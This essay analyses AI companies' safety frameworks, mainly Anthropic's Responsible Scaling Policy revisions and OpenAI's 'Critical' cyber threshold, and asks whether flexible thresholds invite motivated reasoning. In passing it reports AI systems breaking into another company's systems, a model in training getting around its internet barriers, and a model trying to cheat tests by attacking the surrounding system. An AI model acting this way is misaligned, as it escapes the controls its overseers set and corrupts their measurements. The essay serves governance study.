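Karnofsky also reports a large benefit from Anthropic's scaling policy. He believes that the company's models would resist jailbreaks less well today without something very much like it. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy required protection against jailbreaks.

The policy mattered at least as much outside the research team. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap enough to run. Other staff had to answer customers whose harmless requests were blocked and decide whom to exempt. Partners that offer Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers. Many of these people were busy and had their own opinions about what was dangerous. A public goal backed by leadership gave them a common answer, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance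 with the policy, followed up across departments.

A rule that works this way is a forcing function, because its main effect is to make an organization do the work needed to meet it. Karnofsky thinks the pressure came mostly from everyone knowing that the company had publicly declared the goal, so anyone who put it at risk met resistance. He thinks the threat of a pause added little. Publishing a report on the ASL-3 safeguards had a similar effect. When staff proposed weakening a classifier, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

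This part of his account deserves more trust than his list of costs, because it counts against the change he was arguing for. It also fits what Anthropic wrote at the time. A year before the policy changed, the company presented the classifiers as a way to release models that had passed its threshold for weapons. It reported that they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent in automated tests. In a week-long public trial with thousands of participants, one person found a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues report that about 1,700 hours of attacks on the later system produced none, and they credit the British and American government AI institutes with attacking various versions.

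It is harder to say what would have happened without the rule. All four companies whose models Wintermute and colleagues tested (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) run filters outside the model. Perhaps any large developer would have built similar filters. But all four have also published safety frameworks, so comparing them can't separate the effect of a threshold from ordinary caution.

A threshold can force developers to build protections even when it is in the wrong place. Karnofsky is "pretty uncertain" that protection against jailbreaks on a few topics deserved all the effort it received, and he wonders whether moderate protection on many topics would have been better. Even if ASL-3 was a false alarm for the mid-2025 models, it led to classifiers that were running before Fable 5 arrived.

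### Goals within reach

Karnofsky attributes the mixed results to how hard each goal was. He thinks a forcing function works best when its target is ambitious but achievable. Resisting jailbreaks met both conditions. The security goal was either unambitious or unachievable, depending on how it was read. The safeguards for the higher thresholds were nowhere near achievable, and work on them lost the urgency that had driven the ASL-3 work. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste their time, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement did not arrive soon. He compares this to a runner who does better by trying to beat her own record than the world record.

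On this account, an unreachable goal motivates little work but still puts pressure on the people who judge whether a model has crossed the threshold.

But a company can't always tell in advance which goals it can reach. When Anthropic announced its classifiers in 2025, it noted that researchers had described jailbreaks more than ten years earlier and that it knew of no fully robust system in commercial use. A company that limited itself in 2023 to goals that looked achievable could easily have left out jailbreak resistance, which Karnofsky now considers a success and says "turned out" to be achievable.

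The old safeguards were chosen to make the risk low. A company that instead chooses safeguards it can achieve may leave the risk high. If nobody can yet protect a dangerous model from state-backed thieves, a supporter of strict thresholds would say that the company should not build the model, and that the impossible requirement is working as intended. Karnofsky replies that one company's pause would do little good while others continue, but this objection to pausing alone would apply equally to a threshold in exactly the right place.

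A company that chooses its goals by what it can achieve also decides what counts as achievable. Anthropic's current policy includes a public list of safety goals that the company calls ambitious but achievable. Williams and Freund welcome the list but note that Anthropic sets the goals and judges its own progress. Anthropic marked its goal on automated jailbreak-finding as complete in October 2026, which shows that a company can make progress on a target without the threat of a pause. That work built on defenses the company had developed under the stricter rule.

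## Openly dropping a threshold and the credibility of later promises

A company that no longer believes in a threshold can also openly drop it. Under the misplacement argument, this is also a cost, because people who see a company drop one promise will supposedly trust the next one less. Two events in 2026 bear on that claim. Anthropic removed the best-known promise in any safety framework, and an OpenAI model reached the highest level in OpenAI's framework.

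### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic used to call its Responsible Scaling Policy a "public commitment" that it would not build or release models able to cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Readers took this to mean the company would stop if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, leaves that language out.

Williams and Freund explain that the new text divides the old promises into two groups. Some remain promises that Anthropic will keep whatever its competitors do. The main one is to maintain at least the ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. The more demanding ones, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model's weights, became "industry-wide recommendations", which Anthropic will "strive to advance" but does not promise to follow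 alone.

At the threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic promises to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the public list of safety goals that came with the new version of its policy. But the company calls those goals "no hard commitments", so it has promised to pursue them without promising to achieve them. If a model could replace an entry-level researcher, the older policy required Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

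In return, Anthropic agreed to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report assesses the danger from the company's models, including unreleased ones that add significant risk, and explains why the company is going ahead. If Anthropic justifies a release in a report partly on the ground that the model adds little to the danger other developers already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve it. A third party reviews a report only if it concerns an extremely capable model and Anthropic has made significant redactions to the public version.

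Anthropic mainly argued that the danger depends on what every leading developer does, so a company that stopped alone would fall behind, lose its ability to do safety research and leave the lead to less careful rivals. That argument would have been the same if every threshold had been in the right place. Anthropic also thought the old rules discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, and it called specifying safeguards two levels ahead "overly rigid". Only this last complaint is about acting before the risk was understood. Most of what Anthropic dropped was the "then" half of its if-then commitments, meaning what it had promised to do if a model crossed a threshold.

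Three more versions came out by May 2026. When Anthropic delayed its next training run late that year, it was making a decision at the time rather than following a published rule.

### The escape clause that Anthropic never used

In its 2023 guidance on these policies, METR suggested that a developer reserve the right to exceed its own limits if less careful competitors were racing ahead. METR said a developer that used this clause should state plainly that AI systems posed an immediate risk of catastrophe. Using the clause would then also warn others of the danger, and a company would be reluctant to give such a warning just to launch a product.

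Anthropic's policy had its own clause, in a footnote, which the company widened over time. The 2023 version covered an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor on the way to causing a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI might help prevent. The October 2024 version no longer required an emergency and could be triggered by a rival's ordinary progress. It applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

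Because of the footnote, Williams and Freund regard all the old commitments as conditional in principle. They describe version 3.0 as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't match them. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. If companies knew exactly what their rivals were doing, the two arrangements would have much the same result. But a company often can't tell how well its rivals protect their models, so in many cases the starting point will determine which safeguards it uses.

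Anthropic could have kept the old text and used the clause when it had to, but Karnofsky preferred to revise early. He had come to think that METR's language overestimated what tests could show, which makes the clause very hard to use honestly. A company in the grey zone doesn't know whether its model poses an immediate risk of catastrophe, so it can't truthfully say that it does. Using Anthropic's own version, by contrast, would have given the company a reason to play down the danger. With either version, Anthropic would have had to argue its case with a finished model waiting for release, under the kind of pressure Karnofsky had described.

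One objection to revising a rule in a quiet month is that it harms the company less than publicly declaring an emergency, and that harm was the reason to have the exit clause. In the toy model, an exit with a heavy penalty gave the best result because the company used it only when the rule was badly wrong. Anthropic avoided the penalty by changing the rule beforehand. Williams and Freund concede that an actual pause would have been a credible sign of serious risk and might have pushed governments or rivals to act. They also concede that a Risk Report that finds the risk unacceptable and then defends the release won't have the same effect.

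### What critics said Anthropic had broken

Several critics said Anthropic had broken its word, relying mostly on what its staff had told them. One recalled more than a dozen conversations in which employees said that the policy bound the company in advance and that he should hold it to this. Another said people had chosen jobs because of the promise to pause. Karnofsky accepted that it had been easy to get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. He added that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom, or about what plans people had made as a result.

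The critics also disputed the company's claim that the change was ordinary revision. One wrote that people had expected a new kind of policy to change, but they expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards as it learned more, and they had supported the policy only because of its if-then structure. Karnofsky replied that big projects often end up almost unrecognizable, and that he would never have agreed to a policy in which only the details could change. He also said his case for if-then commitments had always depended on governments turning them into law, and that political will for this had fallen well short of what he had hoped.

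An older, stronger objection is that if a company can rewrite a commitment whenever it likes, a pause depends on its leaders thinking it wise, and the published conditions only describe their current opinion. On this view, Anthropic had little to break in 2026, because the text had never bound it.

Anthropic does not seem to have breached the policy's text. It had not declared any model past a threshold for which it lacked the safeguards, the policy allowed amendments, and the footnote allowed exceptions. But it did break an expectation that its own staff had encouraged. Williams and Freund similarly write that Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct it, and that some people trust its new commitments less as a result.

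### OpenAI's Critical threshold, as written and rewritten

OpenAI set a threshold for extreme hacking ability in December 2023 in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), where it described its risk levels as "speculative". In April 2025, OpenAI kept the name "Critical" in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) but changed most of the threshold's definition and consequences. In September 2026, it concluded that Astra had reached the threshold.

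| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Finds and exploits unknown flaws, without human help, in | "all software projects" | "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Or plans and carries out a novel attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal | Yes | Yes |
| Further development | Only if safeguards bring the remaining risk down to "high" or lower | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
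| Release | Only if the remaining risk is "medium" or lower | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Outside checks | Independent audits, as often as an internal advisory group decides | Independent tests where OpenAI thinks them warranted and feasible |

Read literally, the first condition of the 2023 trigger was almost impossible to meet, because no test could establish that a model can break all software. The 2025 wording is lower and easier to test, which mattered when Astra arrived. OpenAI reported that the model had fully compromised a hardened web browser, gained complete control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account, and used two previously unknown flaws while attempting a different test. In summing up why Astra was Critical, the company cited the ability to exploit many well-protected systems, which is the condition it had rewritten. Under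 the 2023 text, the same evidence fits the "high" level better, since that level covered exploits against hardened targets without human help.

OpenAI's 2025 revision made its threshold trigger earlier, whereas people who worry about companies editing their own thresholds usually have the opposite in mind. But the revision also loosened what must happen once a model crosses the threshold. Under the 2023 version, a model at the top level had to come down two levels, to "medium", before release. The 2025 version abolished "medium" and required only that the safeguards be sufficient. The advisory group considers whether they are, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

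### What OpenAI stopped and on what terms it released Astra

Some of the pauses began before anyone at OpenAI had linked Astra to the Critical level. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped its research systems from running its leading models where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

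The threshold led to further limits on August 7, when OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical. The company paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and it began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. As of August 18, a significant number of projects and the company's largest planned training run were still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28, and most of the pauses had ended by the time it announced four days later that Astra was Critical.

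Whether this was the halt that the framework called for depends on how strictly one reads the 2025 text, which required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. A strict reader would expect all development of Astra to stop on August 7 and resume once there was a standard that others could look at. A lenient reader would say that OpenAI specified its requirements that same day and stopped whatever fell short of them. *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. In tests that offered a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding system, the predecessor tried to in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none. The post doesn't say what result would have been too low, so an outsider can see that the safeguards improved but can't tell whether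 they met a standard.

At release, a small group of testers got the most advanced cyber functions, and other defenders were to get access later through a vetting program. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that its filters might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

Eight weeks after the designation, OpenAI released a second Critical model much more widely. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that every paying subscriber on the main plans could use it, at half the price of its predecessor, and that OpenAI gave reading invoices as an example of a suitable job. The model keeps the protections built for Astra. If they work, the public can use the product without reaching its dangerous ability, as a threshold for safeguards should ensure, but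 if they fail, OpenAI has made that ability cheaper and available to many more people.

OpenAI did hold back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It also stopped training and testing its most capable models after September 20, when a model in training got around the barriers between it and the internet. This containment failure triggered the halt, and the Critical threshold played no obvious part. The halt lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's account.

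The framework has lagged behind all this. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached Critical, but it did not. It announced a rewrite on August 18. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any major reinforcement-learning run, and adds that a framework to codify this is still being developed. In late October, Help Net Security was still citing the April 2025 version as the one that defined Critical. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, describes safety reviews at the research, staff use and public release stages. By then the company's practice was stricter than its framework in several respects, but a company can relax its practice with less chance of anyone noticing than if it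 changed a written rule.

OpenAI kept the name of its 2023 "Critical" threshold but lowered the trigger and made the consequence more flexible. It made both changes more than a year before it had built Astra, the model that met the threshold. The threshold still led the company to delay work it wanted to do. People who read "Critical" in 2023 as a point at which OpenAI would stop building did not get what they expected, though the 2023 text had never quite said it would stop.

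### Why people stop trusting a promise

When a company drops a threshold, people may doubt its competence because the threshold was wrong, its reliability because it abandoned the threshold, or its honesty because it had presented the threshold as firmer than it was. The misplacement argument holds only if the damage comes from the abandonment and early thresholds are especially likely to be abandoned. If the damage comes from overstating how firm the threshold was, a company can avoid it by describing its early thresholds accurately.

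OpenAI's case separates the effect of admitting an error from the effect of making weak promises fairly well. Hardly anyone could have kept to a standard as broad as "all software projects", and OpenAI openly replaced it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible than the old one. It raised moderate concerns about the cyber thresholds, but its main criticism was that the text no longer committed the company to much. This criticism is about the weakness of the current promises and has little to do with OpenAI having admitted an error.

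Readers also take promises to be firmer than they are. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* summarized the old Critical level as an instruction to stop training, ideally return to an earlier version of the model, and delete it if necessary. The 2023 text allowed development to continue if safeguards reduced the remaining risk to "high", and it did not mention deletion. A reader relying on the summary would have seen Astra's release as the collapse of a promise, rather than as the company using a judgment it had always reserved.

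Anthropic's staff had strengthened their own promise in conversation, which widened the gap and made the company partly responsible for it. Williams and Freund offer a small piece of evidence on how much this matters. They say the loss of the pause commitment worried them less than it worried others, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause and partly because they knew about the escape clause. They had expected less from the commitment, so losing it affected them less. But they also find Anthropic's reasons largely convincing, which may explain their calm as much as knowing about the escape clause does.

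How a company presented a threshold should affect how much even a dispassionate observer trusts it after it drops that threshold. As a hypothetical example, suppose people think a company is equally likely to be reliable, dropping promises only for good reason, or opportunistic, dropping 90 percent of them once they become burdensome. If the company described its threshold as a first attempt in a new field, even a reliable company might have to drop it 60 percent of the time, so dropping it lowers the chance that the company is reliable from 50 percent to 40 percent. If the company described the threshold as a firm commitment, a reliable company would have checked that it could keep it and would drop it perhaps 20 percent of the time, so dropping it lowers the chance to 18 percent.

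A company gains more trust by keeping a firm promise than by keeping a provisional one. In this example, keeping a firm promise when doing so is expensive raises the chance that the company is reliable to 89 percent, compared with 80 percent for a provisional promise. A company that wants a promise to earn a lot of trust therefore has to risk losing more if it breaks that promise. Anthropic got the goodwill of a firm promise for more than two years and then correctly pointed out that the wording was provisional.

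### How people received the pledges of late 2026

If dropping a threshold discredits a company's later promises, the effect should have shown up by the autumn of 2026, when AI companies made several new pledges. Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by promising that OpenAI would do the same. A rival that thought Anthropic's promises were worthless after February would have had little reason to match this one. But making the promise took little effort, and Altman may have cared more about how OpenAI looked next to Anthropic than about whether Anthropic would follow through.

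OpenAI signed its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fell short of the access Altman had promised. He noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that companies had signed in September, and did not mention Altman's pledge. He took this as a sign that the company was retreating from the stronger promise, and hoped he was wrong.

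This is about the most direct evidence of people discounting a pledge, but it fits the misplacement argument badly. The doubts were about OpenAI, which had not openly abandoned its threshold. They came from comparing what Altman said in September with what the company signed in November, and did not depend on the history of a threshold.

Other doubts that autumn were about whether outsiders could verify what companies said, which would be a problem even for a company that had kept all its commitments. At the end of November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide capability limits. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that the company gave the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards. OpenAI suggested basing the limits partly on a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει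 όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), relaying reporting by TechCrunch, noted that the published values come from OpenAI's internal code and that third parties can't confirm them.

Officials have had their own reasons to distrust developers. In November California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as saying that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. The complaint, as reported, is about what OpenAI's models did and how the company ran its business, not a revised threshold. A state that can sue also has less need to trust a company's promises. Since California's law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, a dropped commitment matters there mainly because it leaves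 the state with less to enforce.

Independent ratings of safety frameworks are poor evidence of how openly dropping a threshold affects the credibility of later promises, because the raters grade the documents. If a grade fell after version 3.0, the weaker text could explain the drop even if the raters believed the company as much as before.

The evidence that a dropped threshold damages later promises is therefore thin, partly because of timing. Between February and November, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems and both companies paused some work, so any general loss of trust has several possible causes. The people most affected by Anthropic's change also may not have shown it in public. Someone who turns down a job there, or a legislator who decides voluntary frameworks aren't worth citing, leaves no record an outsider can count.

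Williams and Freund worried that other companies would treat Anthropic's revision as permission to weaken their own frameworks. By then, eleven others had adopted similar documents, many modeled on Anthropic's. OpenAI's conduct since February has not supported this worry so far, since the company became stricter after the summer's incidents. But it has not yet published its rewritten framework, where any loosening would show.

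### Judging each change on its merits

One reply to the credibility premise is that observers should ask whether the reasons for each change are good and the new rule is better, and adjust their trust accordingly, rather than punish revision as such. Williams and Freund more or less did this with version 3.0. Their first reaction was negative, but they became more positive after working through the text, because they valued the Risk Reports and the Roadmap and thought it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave in place a promise it would not follow.

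They also made criticisms that counting broken promises would have missed. Anthropic could have made more commitments that don't depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases very capable models. And if the real obstacle is that acting alone puts companies at too great a disadvantage, Anthropic should by its own reasoning push harder for regulation than it has. Judging a company's decision on the merits can therefore be tougher than concluding that it broke its word, and more useful to a company that wants to do better.

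One weakness of the reply is that it relies on observers to read a long policy, its predecessor and the footnotes, and then judge claims about competitors and security that only the company can check. Two specialists needed time to change their minds, and most employees, customers and legislators will never spend that time.

People rely on a promise so that they don't have to judge the matter again later. An engineer who joined Anthropic because it had promised to pause if necessary was relying on that promise, and so, perhaps, was a legislator who thought the company's policy made a law less urgent. If they have to assess every revision on its merits, the promise is no more useful to them than a well-argued announcement. A good reason for dropping a commitment clears the company of blame, but people still can't plan around its next one.

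Anthropic's record affects the credibility of its later promises, even if it had a good reason for each change. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy was the second time in 16 months that the company had replaced a trigger or its consequence with something softer, after the change to its autonomy threshold in October 2024. An outsider could fully accept both explanations and still expect a third revision when the next threshold becomes burdensome.

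Such an outsider would want checks that don't depend on the company's word, and some of the November agreements partly meet that need. Apollo Research is placing six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

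## The case that flexibility serves motivated reasoning

Defenders of firm thresholds can grant that AI executives are sincere. The people who decide whether a threshold applies, and whether to rewrite it, usually gain from carrying on. The evidence is seldom clear enough to rule out carrying on, and each decision to do so has a respectable reason when taken alone. Outsiders hear the reasons but can't see how much the company's interest contributed, so they can't tell a company that has learned something from one that has weakened an inconvenient rule. If this is true, a company that is free to revise its limits will loosen them over the years without anyone having set out to, and a flawed limit that is hard to change may protect the public better.

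### Who decides

The fullest evidence on who decides comes from SaferAI, a group that grades AI companies' risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Two researchers did the first marking, and two more checked all 780 marks for consistency. Firm promises ("we will") scored higher than loose ones ("we may consider"). The researchers graded only the published text, so the marks are too low for companies that do more than they promise and too high for those that break their promises. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework.

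Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and OpenAI scored 33. The median was 18, and Cohere scored lowest, with 8. These scores are weak evidence of bias, because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. But the high standard doesn't fully explain the low scores, since a company that copied the best passage on each criterion from its peers would have scored 54.

The governance scores are more useful here. OpenAI's leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made these decisions. Seven of the twelve developers left out internal audits, and only OpenAI and Naver clearly gave a board committee a say. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports, although OpenAI has since partly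 made that promise in its agreement with Apollo Research.

The decider is nearly always an interested party. That interest may not distort the decision, because a developer also has a strong interest in avoiding a disaster. But a disaster is uncertain and would mostly hurt other people, while a delay hurts the company at once. Experiments give some reason to expect distortion. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005) found that people judging candidates for police chief redefined the job's requirements to suit male candidates, but not when they had committed to the criteria beforehand.

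The pressure probably also grows. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (May 2025) reports that an unnamed senior safety researcher at a leading AI company expected voluntary rules to work only until companies got close to human-level AI, when competition would take over.

### Room for the convenient reading

Stelling and colleagues found that most of the frameworks use discretionary language about pausing. On whether a company clearly commits to halt development if its safeguards fall short, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored highest, at 50 percent, and the other eight scored 25 percent or less. Even xAI's score rests on a sentence saying it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", so xAI first has to decide what would justify them.

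The triggers are similarly loose. Eight of the twelve scored 10 percent or less on stating thresholds in numbers, and most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help is meaningful. None scored above 10 percent on numerical standards for protection against misuse, such as a requirement that fewer than one jailbreak attempt in a hundred succeed.

OpenAI's framework comes closer than most to fixing its criteria in advance, but it still leaves much to judgment. OpenAI sets scores on its automated tests that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold. If the model stays below them, the company's internal advisory group may conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability. If the model goes above them, the group weighs all the evidence, including doubts about the test, and can order a deeper study. Unwelcome results can therefore get more scrutiny than welcome ones. There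 is a good reason for this, since the tests are easier than the real task and a high score proves little, but someone who wanted to avoid crossing the threshold would do the same. The framework also asks the group to recommend steps that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm.

OpenAI has built in some protection against flattering results. It tests versions of its models that rarely refuse, and it treats each result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding ways to get better performance from the same model.

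The first use of ASL-3 is the best evidence that uncertainty does not always favor the company. When Anthropic could not tell whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it had begun preparing them while its newest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, because it expected that a later model might. The policy let Anthropic release a model under a higher standard than it was sure the model required, and the company used that discretion to be more careful.

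The decision was easier because the safeguards were ready. Anthropic had also just lowered the requirements for the security safeguards.

### The insider footnote

On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy. The ASL-3 security standard lists the attackers from whom the company must protect its model weights. Until then, the only insiders explicitly excluded from that list were highly sophisticated ones controlled by a state. The new footnote excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic called this "a minor revision".

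Its reason was that ASL-3 mainly addressed the danger from novice weapon-makers, and stolen weights are a small part of that danger. Someone with no expertise is unlikely to steal a model from a well-defended company, and would more probably ask a public one.

The day after the launch, a critic raised several objections to the change. Nobody outside knew how many employees had this kind of access, so the exemption might cover a large share of the technical staff. A criminal who takes over an employee's account gains that employee's access, so a company that doesn't defend against insiders may not be well defended against outsiders either. Thieves might also steal a model for other reasons and let it spread. Above all, ASL-3 has to be good enough until a model reaches the next level, so it will protect models much more capable than the one that first triggers it.

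The critic also suspected that Anthropic had been about to miss its own standard, because he saw little other reason for it to change the wording that week. He allowed for other explanations, for example that the company might have met the old wording with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep up.

If Karnofsky is right that Anthropic could not realistically have guarded against skilled insiders in the time available, that helps the company's case, because it corrected a requirement it could not have met with reasonable effort. But the critic's suspicion could also be true. The approaching deadline may have led the company both to discover that the requirement was unrealistic and to change it. With the invented companies Alder and Birch, an observer could compare the date of the doubts with the date of the test score. Here, an observer would need to know when Anthropic's staff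 first thought the old wording was wrong, and the public learned of the change only eight days before the release.

### How reasonable steps add up

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, the next level up, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete reported that this promise was missing from the policy in force when Opus 4 came out. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company also pointed out that it had defined the capability thresholds above ASL-3, and it had tested Opus 4 against them. But it no longer had the detailed tests for early warning signs that the 2023 text called for. Anthropic's main list of policy changes left out the dropped promise, though a marked-up copy of the policy linked from the same page showed it.

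When Anthropic removed that promise in October 2024, the change had no immediate effect because no model was at ASL-3. Seven months later, the old text would have required work that the new text did not. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the same revision also narrowed the 2023 policy from containment, which covers both theft of a model and a model copying itself out of the company's systems, to security against theft alone.

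A company can drift toward looser limits even if it makes no mistake in any single review. Suppose it has ten thresholds, five of them a point too strict and five a point too loose, so that on average they are right. It reviews a threshold only when one of its models reaches it, which happens first with the strict ones. If it reviews honestly and corrects all five strict thresholds before it reviews any loose ones, its thresholds will be half a point too loose on average.

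Stelling and colleagues could compare versions of two developers' frameworks because the developers changed them during the grading. xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout its text between February and August 2025, dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards, and changed a statement that it would notify law enforcement immediately to one that it might notify them. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils that reviewed its decisions with a reference to an "appropriate governance function". Its threshold for AI research had described a substantial speed-up, such as a doubling, compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. The new version removed the example and replaced the dates with "historical rates".

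These changes may have affected only the public text, since a company could tighten its practice while simplifying its documents. But neither company clearly justified the changes, and Stelling and colleagues argue that unless a company explains or lists its changes, outsiders can't distinguish adaptation from weakening. They contrast this with Anthropic's version 3.0, which dropped more but came with a long public explanation.

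The table sets out the main revisions, with a rough judgment of their direction and of whether a model was near the relevant threshold.

| Date | Revision | Looser or tighter | Threshold within reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic turns its autonomy threshold into a checkpoint, adds one for AI research and drops the promise on ASL-4 | Mostly looser | Apparently not |
| April 2025 | OpenAI lowers the bar for "Critical" hacking ability, loosens the terms of release and adds a clause about rivals | Trigger tighter, consequences looser | "High" nearly, "Critical" not yet |
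| May 2025 | Anthropic leaves more insiders out of ASL-3 security | Looser | Yes |
| August 2025 | xAI removes the specific capability thresholds in its draft | Looser | Yes, on cyber tests |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind makes its thresholds less specific | Looser | Unclear |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone and adds Risk Reports | Looser on stopping, tighter on reporting | Partly |

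Every row of the table contains some loosening. If companies were changing thresholds only because they had learned more, one might expect them to find as many too loose as too strict. The clearest tightening, OpenAI's lower bar for "Critical", came 16 months before any of its models reached that level, so it did not yet restrict the company.

But the pattern has another explanation. If the first frameworks were more ambitious than anyone could manage, as Karnofsky says of Anthropic's, most honest corrections would loosen them. The timing is ambiguous too. A company learns most about a threshold when a model gets close to it, because that is when tests give informative results and engineers have to build the safeguards. That is also when the threshold starts to cost money, so the company gains knowledge and a motive to loosen the threshold at the same time. We can't separate the two influences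 using six revisions by four companies, and people are more likely to notice and record a loosening than a tightening.

### A rival's conduct as a reason

A company can also loosen its safeguards without finding any fault in its threshold, by pointing to what other companies do. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has a section for this. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done. It must also:

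- judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- acknowledge the change publicly;
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was willing to consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium". That account leaves out the conditions, which prevent OpenAI from making the change in secret or from copying a competitor with no safeguards at all.

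The weak point is that OpenAI decides whether the overall risk has meaningfully increased. Once one careless company has released a dangerous model, the next company can truthfully say that its own release adds little, and so can the one after that. Requiring OpenAI to keep stronger safeguards than its rival also ties its minimum standard to the least careful developer instead of to the danger.

Another passage of the framework has no such conditions. When the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the existing risk from other companies' models. OpenAI could therefore take a rival's conduct into account in an ordinary release decision without using the clause, and the passage does not require it to announce that it has done so.

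Stelling and colleagues found comparable terms elsewhere. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision lets it justify a release by arguing that the model adds little risk beyond that of competitors' models. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so it stops applying once a rival's model can do the same. If one company lowers its standards, the baseline drops for the others. Stelling and colleagues also report the opposing view of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could disadvantage careful companies when others proceed with weaker safeguards.

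### Relying on staff and outside readers

Karnofsky accepts that vague policies leave more room for motivated reasoning, and that a company free to do the right thing is also free to do nothing. Anthropic's current policy requires it to publish Risk Reports and a Roadmap, but doesn't require them to be good.

He relies on people to make up for this. Inside the company, a team that misses a published goal embarrasses everyone, annoys its leaders and suffers in performance reviews. Readers outside the company can compare what different developers publish. If Anthropic's reports are good and other companies agree to write their own, he expects those companies to face pressure to match them, though how much will depend on how worried people are about AI.

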